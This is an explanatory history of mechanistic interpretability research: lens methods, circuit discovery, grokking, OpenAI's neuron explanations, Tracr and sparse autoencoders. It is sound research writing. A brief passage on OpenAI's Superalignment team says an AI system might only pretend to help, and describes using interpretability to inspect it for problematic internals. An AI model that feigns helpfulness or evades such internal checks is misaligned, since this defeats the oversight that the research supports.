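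NLP researchers had been using sparse codes to make word vectors easier to interpret since at least 2018. The newcomers, using sparse autoencoders, put much more effort into separating the meanings of polysemantic neurons and attracted many more people to the problem. The old objection to probes still applies to sparse autoencoders, since only an intervention can show that the model uses what they find.

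## Independent researchers, training programmes and open tools, 2020 to 2024

Studying the inside of a small model requires far less equipment than training a large one. OpenAI released the weights of GPT-2 in 2019, and the smallest version runs on a laptop or in a free Google Colab notebook, a web page that runs code on Google's computers. EleutherAI, a research group started by volunteers on the chat service Discord, released larger models for anyone to download, including GPT-Neo and GPT-J in 2021 and the Pythia family, with snapshots from throughout training, in 2023. Someone who could program and knew some linear algebra could therefore repeat an experiment soon after reading about it, without a job at a laboratory or a place at a university.

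### The logit lens

In *interpreting GPT* (2020), a post on LessWrong, a blogger known as nostalgebraist took GPT-2's last step, which turns the residual stream into a score for each token, and applied it after earlier layers, as if the model had stopped there. Researchers call the scores logits, so nostalgebraist called the method the logit lens. If U is the model's own output matrix, then, leaving aside some rescaling,

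scores after layer k = U hₖ.

Unlike a probe, the lens needs no labels or training. When nostalgebraist ran it on the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, the earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later layers gave words of the right kind, often close to the final predictions long before the last layer. For example, the top guess after "aut" was "oreceptor" before it became "oregressive". The method works because the layers share one residual stream, and it would produce gibberish if each layer rotated the vector.

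The lens also misses some information. In a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicts the second "plasma", but the lens shows it as the top guess only in the very last layers. The model must have carried the word forward in a form the lens did not detect.

The results also depend on the model. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reported that the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. The tuned lens did better by first passing each layer's vector through a simple translation trained for that layer. A trained translation might do some of the predicting itself, much as Hewitt and Liang's probes could memorise labels. EleutherAI therefore also ran causal experiments, which indicated that the tuned lens uses features similar to those the model uses.

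### Tools, problem lists and short fellowships

Anthropic's researchers had an internal tool, Garcon, for examining activations. When Neel Nanda left the company to do independent research, he "got extremely frustrated" with the free alternatives, which were good for running or training models but not for examining their internals. He wrote TransformerLens (2022), a free software library, and drew heavily on Garcon for its core features. The library can save any activation and lets a researcher edit or replace it while the model runs, so a patching experiment takes a few lines of code. Later versions load more than 50 open models.

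Nanda also gave beginners problems to work on. His *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a series of forum posts from the winter of 2022–23, covered toy language models, real ones, algorithmic tasks and superposition, among other topics. He rated each problem by difficulty, from a few days' work for a beginner to several months, and a reader made a spreadsheet where people could find collaborators. By July 2024 Nanda no longer recommended the list, partly because it did not mention sparse autoencoders.

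MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) is a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe it as a key point of entry since 2021 for people from outside machine learning. In summer 2024 it supported about 90 scholars and 40 mentors, with ten weeks of research in Berkeley, but many worked on subjects other than interpretability, such as AI governance. ARENA, a course in London, taught the engineering skills needed for the research and put its exercises online for free. Neuronpedia, a website launched in 2023, lets visitors look up what a neuron or feature responds to without running any code. Anthropic later used it to share diagrams that its researchers had not yet analysed.

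Redwood Research, a non-profit in Berkeley, tried putting many beginners to work at once. In October 2022 it announced REMIX, the Redwood Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment, and expected to accept 30 to 50 people for at least a month that winter. Redwood offered to pay for their time, housing and travel, and did not require experience in interpretability. In the first week, participants would learn the software on Monday, replicate results about induction heads on Tuesday and part of Redwood's latest circuit by Friday. They would then investigate new behaviours in small groups.

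### Adding numbers on a circle

In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues described grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples, makes no visible progress for a long time and then suddenly gets new examples right. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues reverse engineered a network that learned modular addition this way. Modular addition works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2.

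The researchers trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The model soon got all of those right, but it did badly on the remaining sums until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

The network had learned to place each number on a circle and add the angles. On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which makes 9 the pair (0, −1) and 5 the pair (−0.87, 0.5). Simply adding the pairs would not add the angles, so the attention and MLP layers have to multiply:

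cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

The pair (0.5, 0.87) is at 60°, the position of 2. The output weights then score each candidate answer by the cosine of the angle between it and this point. The right answer scores 1, but 3 is only 30° away and scores 0.87. A second circle, on which each hour is 150°, widens the margin:

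| Candidate | 30° circle | 150° circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

With 113 numbers on a single circle, the closest wrong answer would score 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied in most detail used five circles, each with a different step size, or frequency.

The evidence for this explanation is unusually strong. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network perform much worse, while removing everything else reduced its loss by 70%. When the researchers replaced 433 of the 512 MLP neurons with formulas built from sines and cosines, the loss rose by only 3%.

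They then used the explanation to study training with two measures. *Restricted loss* is the network's loss when only the five frequencies remain in its output, so it falls as the circle method improves. *Excluded loss* is the network's loss on the training sums when those frequencies are removed. It is low while the network can answer from memory and rises as the network comes to depend on the circle method.

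| Passes through the data | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on new sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | rises | begins to fall | stays high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

The network therefore learned the circle method gradually, well before its answers to new sums improved. Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Nanda explained in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) that the memorised answers had been adding noise. Training included weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights and which Hinton had also used. The circle method needs smaller weights than memorisation does, so weight decay eventually removed the memorised answers, and accuracy on new sums jumped.

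Both measures require knowing which frequencies the finished network uses, so Nanda and colleagues could use them to explain the jump only after training. They had no general way to predict when a jump would happen. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts how other researchers later found that different training settings can produce different mechanisms for the same task.

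### A circuit for choosing a name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues at Redwood studied a behaviour of GPT-2 small, a real language model, in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). The model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In 100,000 such sentences, it gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

The researchers worked backwards from the answer with a variant of activation patching called path patching. They replaced what one head passes to another with what it would pass in a sentence with three unrelated names, leaving that head's other connections alone. If this reduced the gap between the scores of "Mary" and "John", the connection mattered. They found 26 heads, which they sorted into seven groups:

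| Group | Active at | Attends to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | "went" | first "John" | record that the token before was "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | second "John" | first "John" | signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Induction heads | second "John" | "went" | send the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | "to" | second "John" | reduce the name movers' attention to "John" |
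| Name mover heads | "to" | "Mary" | raise the score of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover heads | "to" | "Mary" | lower the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover heads | "to" | varies | take over if the name movers stop working |

The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John. These heads mostly receive a pointer to the first "John", not the name itself. Changing the position information from the duplicate token and induction heads did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads, while changing the name but keeping its position did less than 8%. Induction heads were therefore useful for more than copying the next token. The researchers suspected that the negative heads help the model avoid overconfident mistakes.

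"Interpretability in the Wild" judged its circuit by three criteria. One was *faithfulness*, which requires the circuit to perform about as well as the whole model. Replacing the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names reduced the gap between the two names' scores from 3.56 to 3.10, or 87% of the original.

*Completeness* requires the circuit to include everything the model uses for the task, so removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model should leave the two performing alike. The two performed similarly when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole groups, but a search for the worst cases found sets that left the scores up to 3.09 apart, nearly the size of the original gap. *Minimality* requires every head in the circuit to matter. Removing each one changed the gap by at least 1% of its original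 size after the researchers had removed suitable other heads.

A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came even closer to the whole model's score, within 0.1, but failed easy tests of completeness. Removing all the name movers from the model lowered its score by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. A circuit can therefore match a model on ordinary sentences and still lack parts the model would use if others failed.

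Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to find a way to make the model fail. Because the circuit detects repeated names, they expected a second mention of Mary to cause errors. Adding "Mary had a good day" before the final sentence raised how often the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%, while an extra mention of John lowered it to 0.4%. They conceded that someone could have found this trick without the circuit. They also left the MLP layers unexplained, although GPT-2 small could not do the task without them. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still used the task as a test case.

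### Automating the search

Finding those 26 heads took a great many patching experiments. Arthur Conmy, who had worked on the name circuit, then led an attempt to automate them with support from REMIX. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced an algorithm called ACDC. A researcher chooses a set of prompts, a matching set of corrupted prompts and a threshold τ, and the program does the following:

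1. Start with every connection between the model's components.
2. Go through the components from the output back to the input. For each one, take its incoming connections one at a time and replace what they carry with activations from the corrupted prompts.
3. Measure how far the predictions now differ from the whole model's. If the difference has grown by less than τ, remove the connection permanently. Otherwise, restore it.

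In symbols, if G is the whole model and H is what remains of it, the program removes a connection e when

D(G‖H without e) − D(G‖H) < τ.

D is the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart. Suppose τ is 0.01 and D is 0.030. If cutting a connection raises D to 0.034, the program removes it, because the increase is less than τ. If cutting the next one would raise D to 0.060, the program keeps it.

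Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on circuits that researchers had already found by hand. One of these circuits lets GPT-2 small continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's connections, out of about 32,000, and recovered all five types of component in the circuit. The earlier researchers had also found all 68 connections.

On the name task, ACDC usually missed the negative heads, which work against the right answer. Removing them does little harm by most measures, so the program found them only at very low thresholds. Its results also varied with the corrupted prompts and the measure of success, and in one case with the order in which it tested connections. The handmade circuits were an imperfect standard for judging it, since they probably included unnecessary connections and lacked important ones. Researchers also still had to work out what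 each remaining component did.

### Fast publication and uneven review

Forum posts let researchers build on one another's work quickly. Nanda and Tom Lieberum posted an analysis of grokking in 2022, before the conference paper on the work appeared. In early 2023, Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak posted on the Alignment Forum, a companion site to LessWrong, about a circuit for completing Python documentation. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on that circuit later the same year.

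Comments could also improve a post. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist had concluded that GPT-2 discards the input token almost immediately, because the KL divergence between its intermediate and final predictions fell sharply after the first layer. Two readers, Gurkenglas and algon33, suggested also measuring from the input, since KL divergence is not a true distance. nostalgebraist added the new plots to the post, which showed a much smaller jump and a surprisingly well-preserved "plasma".

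But nobody had to provide such comments or check a post against earlier research, which helps to explain why academics kept finding their own methods under new names. Redwood expected work by many people in parallel to be "pretty unreliable" without a shared standard of evidence, so it planned to make REMIX participants test serious results with causal scrubbing. This method swaps activations between inputs that are equivalent under a proposed explanation and checks whether the model still performs as well, which can refute the explanation but not confirm it.

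Papers that passed conference review could also be incompletely checked. Wang and colleagues published a paper at a leading machine learning conference while acknowledging that they had skipped some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood called the work "streetlight interpretability" because researchers had picked behaviours they expected to be easy to explain. The term refers to a person who looks for lost keys only where the light is good. When Redwood tried to explain how a model chooses between "is" and "was", it found a huge number of small effects. Shlegeris guessed that this was more typical of language models than the name circuit.

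## OpenAI and Google DeepMind build their own teams, 2021 to 2024

Independent researchers mostly studied models small enough for them to download and run. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had much larger models of their own, as well as the staff and computing power to study them.

### Explaining neurons with GPT-4

Nick Cammarata and Gabriel Goh, who had worked with Olah on curve detectors and CLIP, were still at OpenAI in 2023. By then interpretability was part of the company's work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Cammarata suggested using GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, to explain the neurons of a smaller one, and showed that a simple version worked. The group published the full method in May 2023 in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023).

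The Clarity team had spent months on ten curve detectors. GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, has 307,200 neurons in its MLP layers, far too many for people to study that way. As Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, the method uses language models in place of the human researcher. For each neuron, a program does the following:

1. **Explain.** It shows GPT-4 pieces of text along with the neuron's activation at each token, and asks for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
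2. **Simulate.** It gives GPT-4 the description and a text without the activations, and asks it to predict the activation at each token.
3. **Score.** It calculates the correlation between the predicted and real activations. A perfect match scores 1, and predictions unrelated to the real activations score about 0.

Suppose a neuron responds to mentions of Canada. With invented activations, two possible explanations would score as follows:

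| | Toronto | beat | Boston | in | Ottawa | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activations | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | |
| Predicted from "Canada" | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0.98 |
| Predicted from "cities" | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0.66 |

The group released explanations and scores for all 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 explanations, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI conceded that "the vast majority" scored poorly. Most of the neurons with good explanations were not very interesting, and GPT-4 failed to explain many of the interesting ones. GPT-4 also wrote worse explanations than people did, and the method worked less well on larger models.

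Scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation based on the neuron's responses to them. They also rose when the researchers used a more capable model to write the explanations, or trained the model under study with a different activation function, much as Anthropic had done with SoLU.

OpenAI listed several reasons for the failures. A polysemantic neuron may have no short description, and a neuron may represent something people have no word for. The explanations also cover only which inputs activate a neuron, leaving out how the network computes the activation and what later layers do with it. For example, a neuron active on full stops might make the next word start with a capital letter or help to count sentences, and its explanation would be the same in either case. Explanations also describe only correlations, so even a high-scoring explanation could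 fail on unfamiliar kinds of text.

An explanation that is too broad can still score well. In the example, "cities" would score almost as well as "Canada" on texts that rarely mention cities outside Canada. Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers, found a "don't stop" neuron during the project and was the first to notice that explanations were too broad. EleutherAI later pointed out that a simulation of such a neuron could predict activity on every "stop", whatever the context, and still achieve a high correlation.

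*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the published explanations more strictly, by checking whether each neuron was active on all the texts that mention the concept in its explanation and on no others. Even for the 0.6% of neurons with the most confident explanations, precision was 0.64 and recall 0.50, out of a perfect 1. Interventions on the neurons gave little evidence that they played a causal role in how the model used the concepts. These results are strong evidence against relying on individual explanations, though the explanations could still help a researcher decide which neurons to examine. Other researchers have kept developing the approach. *NeuronScope* (2026) splits a polysemantic neuron's activity into separate meanings before explaining it, and reports higher correlations than methods that write one explanation in a single pass.

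### Interpretability in the Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that aimed to find out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike led the team, and OpenAI promised them 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set out a plan to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use many copies of it to solve the control problem. The team would use automated interpretability to search that system for "problematic internals".

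Leike explained this role in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), a podcast interview. An AI system doing research might behave the same way whether it was helping or only pretending to, so Leike wanted evidence from inside the system. The team would avoid training the system to pass tests of its internals, so that the results remained an independent check. But Leike called interpretability "neither necessary, nor sufficient" for alignment. He thought that tests of behaviour alone might be enough, and that researchers could fully succeed at interpretability and still not know how to align a superintelligent system.

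Leike still thought it would be "crazy" not to try, since researchers can measure and change every activation in a network, which nobody can do with a brain. He most wanted a new discovery about a reward model the size of GPT-4. A reward model scores a language model's answers during training, so a flaw in it can teach the language model bad behaviour. In his view, no interpretability work on language models had yet produced a decisive result.

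William Saunders devised the scoring method for neuron explanations and later managed four people who studied how features work in context. Their work led to the Transformer Debugger, a free tool for examining language models. Saunders wrote in *William S's Shortform* that he resigned on 15 February 2024.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it had never received anything close to the promised computing power, and that executives had routinely refused its requests for more. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Leike's public complaint of "struggling for compute" supports these anonymous accounts, but neither he nor Kahn's sources said how much the shortage had affected interpretability in particular.

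OpenAI co-founder John Schulman took over Leike's role, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wipes out its super AI safety team*, but he had also left by August. Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) named Bills and Wu among the others who left that year. At least five of the ten people who wrote the neuron paper had therefore left. OpenAI continued its interpretability research, first with sparse autoencoders and later with transformers in which most weights are zero.

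### Tracr and the missing answer key

Google DeepMind's early work included a tool for testing interpretability methods and a study of a large language model. Vladimir Mikulik proposed the tool and was the last author, usually the senior one, on both papers. Neel Nanda was at Google DeepMind by July 2023 and later took over the mechanistic interpretability team.

Nobody knows what algorithm training produces in a network, so researchers have no known answer to check their explanations against. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns a known algorithm into the weights of a transformer. The programmer writes the algorithm in RASP, a language whose operations were designed to resemble a transformer's. Some operations act on each position separately, as MLP layers do, and others combine values from several positions, as attention heads do.

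Tracr lists the program's operations and computes which values each variable can take. It then converts each operation into an MLP or attention component, arranges the components in layers so that each component's inputs are computed before it runs, and fills in the weights. Each variable has its own directions in the residual stream, perpendicular to those of the other variables.

For example, one program calculates, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". On the text "x a c x", the compiled model computes:

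| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP layer: is this token "x"? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Attention head: average so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A researcher can run an interpretability method on this model and check whether the method finds these two steps. Conmy and colleagues used Tracr this way to test ACDC.

Compiled models are much tidier than trained ones, so Lindner and colleagues also trained a matrix to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions, keeping the other weights fixed. The counting model worked about as well with six dimensions as with the original 14. With eight, the matrix mostly gave separate dimensions to the variables the task needed, dropped those for irrelevant tokens, and stored the position numbers in overlapping directions. This is superposition in a model that carries out several steps, which the earlier toy networks had not shown.

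However, compression can change the algorithm. A compressed model for sorting numbers was almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs no longer matched those of the original. The compiled model had used a separate dimension for each possible target position, while the compressed one seemed to store the position as a single number. The researchers therefore no longer had an exact account of the algorithm to check an interpretability method against. They also thought it unlikely that anyone would ever compile a full language model, and advised treating success on compiled models as "a minimum bar" for a method.

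### A circuit in a 70-billion-parameter model

Wang and colleagues had found the name circuit in a model with 117 million parameters. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) applied similar methods to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion. The team studied multiple-choice questions with answers labelled A to D. To answer one, a model must both identify the right answer and give the letter beside it. The 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla chose the right letter 26% of the time, about as often as it would by guessing, but scored 32% when the researchers tested it on the text of the answers. The largest model chose the right letter 68% of the time. The team studied only how this model finds the letter, not how it knows the answer.

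The researchers calculated how much each component directly raised the score of the correct letter. Together, 32 of the more than 5,000 attention heads and 13 of the 80 MLP layers accounted for 80% of the positive contributions. When the team copied the activations of these 45 components from one question into a run on another, the model mostly gave the first question's answer.

The 32 heads fell roughly into four groups. "Correct letter" heads attend from the end of the prompt to the right label and copy it. "Uniform" heads attend about equally to all four labels, and "single letter" heads mostly attend to one particular label, whichever answer is right. "Amplification" heads seem to strengthen information already present near the end of the prompt. Before these heads act, "content gatherer" heads bring information from the text of the right answer to the final position. The correct letter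 heads then use it to select a label.

The team then asked what information the correct letter heads use to match an answer with its label. They found that they could reduce the vectors these heads compare to three dimensions with no loss of performance on the original questions. In one head the four labels formed a tetrahedron, the only way to place four points at equal distances from one another in three dimensions. They guessed that the directions meant "first item in a list", "second item" and so on.

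If so, the heads should work with any labels. Changing the punctuation or removing the introductory sentence made little difference. But with random letters such as O, E, B and P, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly and the correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing. The heads therefore represent something partly general and partly specific to A, B, C and D. The study is good evidence that patching and related methods work on a large model, but even after finding the right heads, the team was still far from predicting what they would do with a new kind of prompt.

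### Looking for facts in the MLP layers

The team next studied the transformer's MLP layers, which circuit research had mostly avoided. In December 2023 Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) published *Fact Finding*, a series of five posts on their attempt to explain how these layers store facts. They chose facts because a model benefits from storing as many as possible, which should favour superposition. They asked Pythia 2.8B whether each of 1,500 athletes played baseball, basketball or American football.

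They first narrowed down where the model looks up an athlete's sport. For Michael Jordan, early attention heads bring "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", and five MLP layers then turn the combination into a vector from which a linear probe can read "basketball". Later heads carry the sport to the end of the prompt. When they ran only the five layers on the two parts of each name and applied a probe to the output, they got the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes.

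Adding up evidence from the two names separately would not be enough. Suppose a neuron adds a number for the first name to a number for the surname and is active when the total exceeds a threshold t. If it is active for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, the four numbers add up to more than 2t. The same four numbers make up the totals for "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan", so at least one of those totals must also exceed t, even if neither name belongs to a basketball player.

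One possible solution is that single neurons detect whole names. If m is 1 for "Michael" and j is 1 for "Jordan", then max(0, m + j − 1) is positive only when both are present. A neuron could do this for several athletes and output everything the model has stored about each. If so, the five layers would not depend on one another's results, but cutting the connections between them did considerable damage. The same neurons should also matter for every fact about Jordan, but across nine facts, the neurons that mattered overlapped little.

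The team also considered whether early layers scramble each full name into a distinctive code, which later layers then look up. In the strictest version of this idea, a probe should not be able to identify the sport until the lookup begins, but the probe's accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer. A looser version remained possible, but the researchers found no good way to prove or refute it.

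They did find one neuron that was usually more active for baseball players, and removing it made the model worse at identifying their sport. But it was also active on "External" in the phrase "External links", so even this neuron did not seem to represent baseball alone.

After six or seven person-months of work, the team essentially gave up. It judged the project a failure because it could describe the five layers' inputs and outputs, but not how the neurons turned one into the other. The researchers thought there might be little more to find, because a network has no general rule to learn and has to store each fact separately. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball, for example, does not help anyone work out what George Brett plays. They also acknowledged a weakness in their test, which used only 1,500 facts to study layers with about 10,000 neurons each.

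### Giving up on neurons one at a time

By July 2023, Leike had concluded that "the neurons aren't really what matters here", because they are so often polysemantic. He thought the field needed both automation and a better unit of analysis than the neuron, and that finding the unit was probably harder. Bills and colleagues had made it possible to study every neuron in a model, but automation could not make a polysemantic neuron easy to describe.

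The Google DeepMind team recommended treating the early layers as a black box that turns names into useful vectors and studying how later layers use those vectors. The team saw its failure as evidence against the goal of reverse engineering an entire model. Nanda, who had joined the field hoping to understand everything important in a network, later told Rob Wiblin in an interview that "the ambitious vision just hasn't worked out very well".

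Both labs turned to sparse autoencoders. The Fact Finding team expected them to help identify what a layer represents, but doubted that they would explain how the layer's weights compute those representations.

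## The sparse autoencoder wave, 2022 to 2024

The method OpenAI and Google DeepMind both adopted came from research on vision. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field used a program to learn a set of small patterns from natural photographs, aiming to rebuild any patch of a photograph by adding up just a few of them. The program mostly learned short edges at particular angles, like those that cells in the brain's primary visual cortex respond to. Researchers call this approach sparse coding and the set of patterns a dictionary. A dictionary can have more entries than a patch has pixels, as long as each patch needs only a few entries.

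If the superposition hypothesis is right, each of a language model's activations is the sum of a few directions from a long, unknown list. Zeyu Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning to a transformer in 2021. In December 2022, three months after Anthropic's work on toy models, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge revived the idea in a forum post called *Taking Features out of Superposition with Sparse Autoencoders*. They made artificial activations from features they had chosen, and showed that a simple network could recover those features.

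### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network that learns to output its own input. A sparse autoencoder turns a model's activation x into a longer list of numbers, f, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Each column of W_d is the direction of one dictionary entry, and the matching number in f is the strength of that entry in this activation. Most researchers call the entries features, although nothing guarantees that they match the features the language model uses. Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts only the autoencoder's weights and constants, to lower

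loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …).

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activation. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the features, weighted by λ. Researchers usually fix the length of each column of W_d at 1. Otherwise, training could shrink the penalty just by making the numbers in f tiny and the columns very long.

Suppose a layer outputs two numbers and the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) is 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, but it is also 5 times the third. With b_d set to zero, some of the possible ways to rebuild it are:

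| f₁ | f₂ | f₃ | Squared error | Sum of f | Loss, λ = 0 | Loss, λ = 1 | Loss, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 28 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 0.25 | 4.5 | 0.25 | 4.75 | 18.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 16 |

The first two rows are equally good unless there is a penalty. The penalty favors using one feature over two, because going 5 units straight to a point is shorter than going 3 units in one direction and 4 in another.

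The penalty also makes the feature too weak. The loss is lowest at a strength of 5 − λ/2, which is 4.5 when λ is 1 and 3 when λ is 4. Once λ reaches 10, the loss is lowest with every feature at zero. A higher λ therefore gives fewer active features but a less accurate copy of the activation, and weak features disappear first.

### First results on small models

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues applied the method to Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, whose residual streams have 512 and 1,024 dimensions. A training run took less than an hour on one graphics processor. For their main comparison, they used dictionaries with twice as many entries as the residual stream had dimensions, and scored GPT-4's explanations of 150 features with the method OpenAI had used for neurons.

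In early layers, these features scored far higher than single coordinates, random directions or principal components. The advantage shrank in later layers and had almost vanished by the last one. Many of the explanations were also poor in absolute terms. The first five features in one early layer scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, where the maximum is 1.

Some features had effects that matched their labels. Removing a feature that responded to apostrophes mainly lowered the score of "s" as the next token. On the task of choosing between Mary and John, the researchers also needed fewer edits to change the model's answer when they patched dictionary features than when they patched principal components.

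But the dictionaries lost a lot of information. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the dictionary's reconstructions of them, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. A perplexity of 25 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens.

Anthropic's team had reached the same method after failing to build a model without polysemantic neurons. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) explained the failure using a model with a single neuron, which is either on or off. Four situations, A to D, are equally common, and each is followed by a different token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but must guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always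 guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training to predict text therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even when there is no superposition.

"Towards Monosemanticity" (2023) applied sparse autoencoders to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. The researchers trained the autoencoders on 8 billion of the model's activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and studied one with 4,096 features in the most detail. They worried that more powerful ways of learning a dictionary might find features that the model couldn't use. An autoencoder carries less of this risk because its encoder is about as simple as an MLP layer.

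One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No neuron was equivalent, and the closest match responded to a mixture of languages other than English. A second transformer, trained from different random weights, had a feature whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the Arabic feature.

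The team had picked this feature because it was easy to test. To judge more typical ones, one of the researchers rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which, using examples from the whole range of activations. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. Anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable, and 0 meant that the rater could not guess what the neuron represented. The gap is very large, though the sample was small and had only one rater. Claude also did better with features. Given an explanation of a feature, it could identify which tokens the feature made more likely with 74% accuracy, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% by chance.

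When the model ran on activations rebuilt from the 4,096 features, it kept 79% of the MLP layer's contribution to its performance. With the largest dictionary, it kept 94.5%. Larger dictionaries also divided features more finely, which Bricken and colleagues called feature splitting. The dictionary with 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, while the one with 4,096 had three and the one with 16,384 had many more. They suspected that similar features sit close together in the model and that a small dictionary merges them. If so, a researcher would not need to know the correct number of features in advance, but no single dictionary would be a definitive list of the model's features.

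### Claude 3 Sonnet and the Golden Gate Bridge

It was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tried it on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructed activations explained at least 65% of the variance in the originals.

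Some features were much more abstract than those in the one-layer model. One responded to the misspelled variable "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme code, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responded to other coding mistakes, such as dividing by zero. When the researchers set this feature to three times its normal maximum, Claude predicted an error message for correct code. When they set it to a large negative value, Claude predicted the output that faulty code would have produced if the mistake had been fixed.

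The most famous feature responded to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the autoencoder had learned only from text. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic then let the public talk to Golden Gate Claude, a version of the model with this feature turned up, for 24 hours. This gave many people their first direct experience of interpretability research.

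Activations ten times the normal maximum never occur in ordinary use, so the demonstration reveals little about what the feature normally does. A less dramatic experiment is better evidence because it removed features that were active at their natural strength. The researchers gave Claude the text "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels" and set active features to zero one at a time. The two that most affected its preference for "sad" over "happy" were features for sadness and for wanting to be alone.

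Templeton and colleagues used another model, Claude 3 Opus, to check whether the texts that activated a feature fitted its label. Texts that activated the feature strongly nearly always did. It was much harder to check whether a feature is active *every* time its concept appears, because that required an unbiased sample of texts about the concept.

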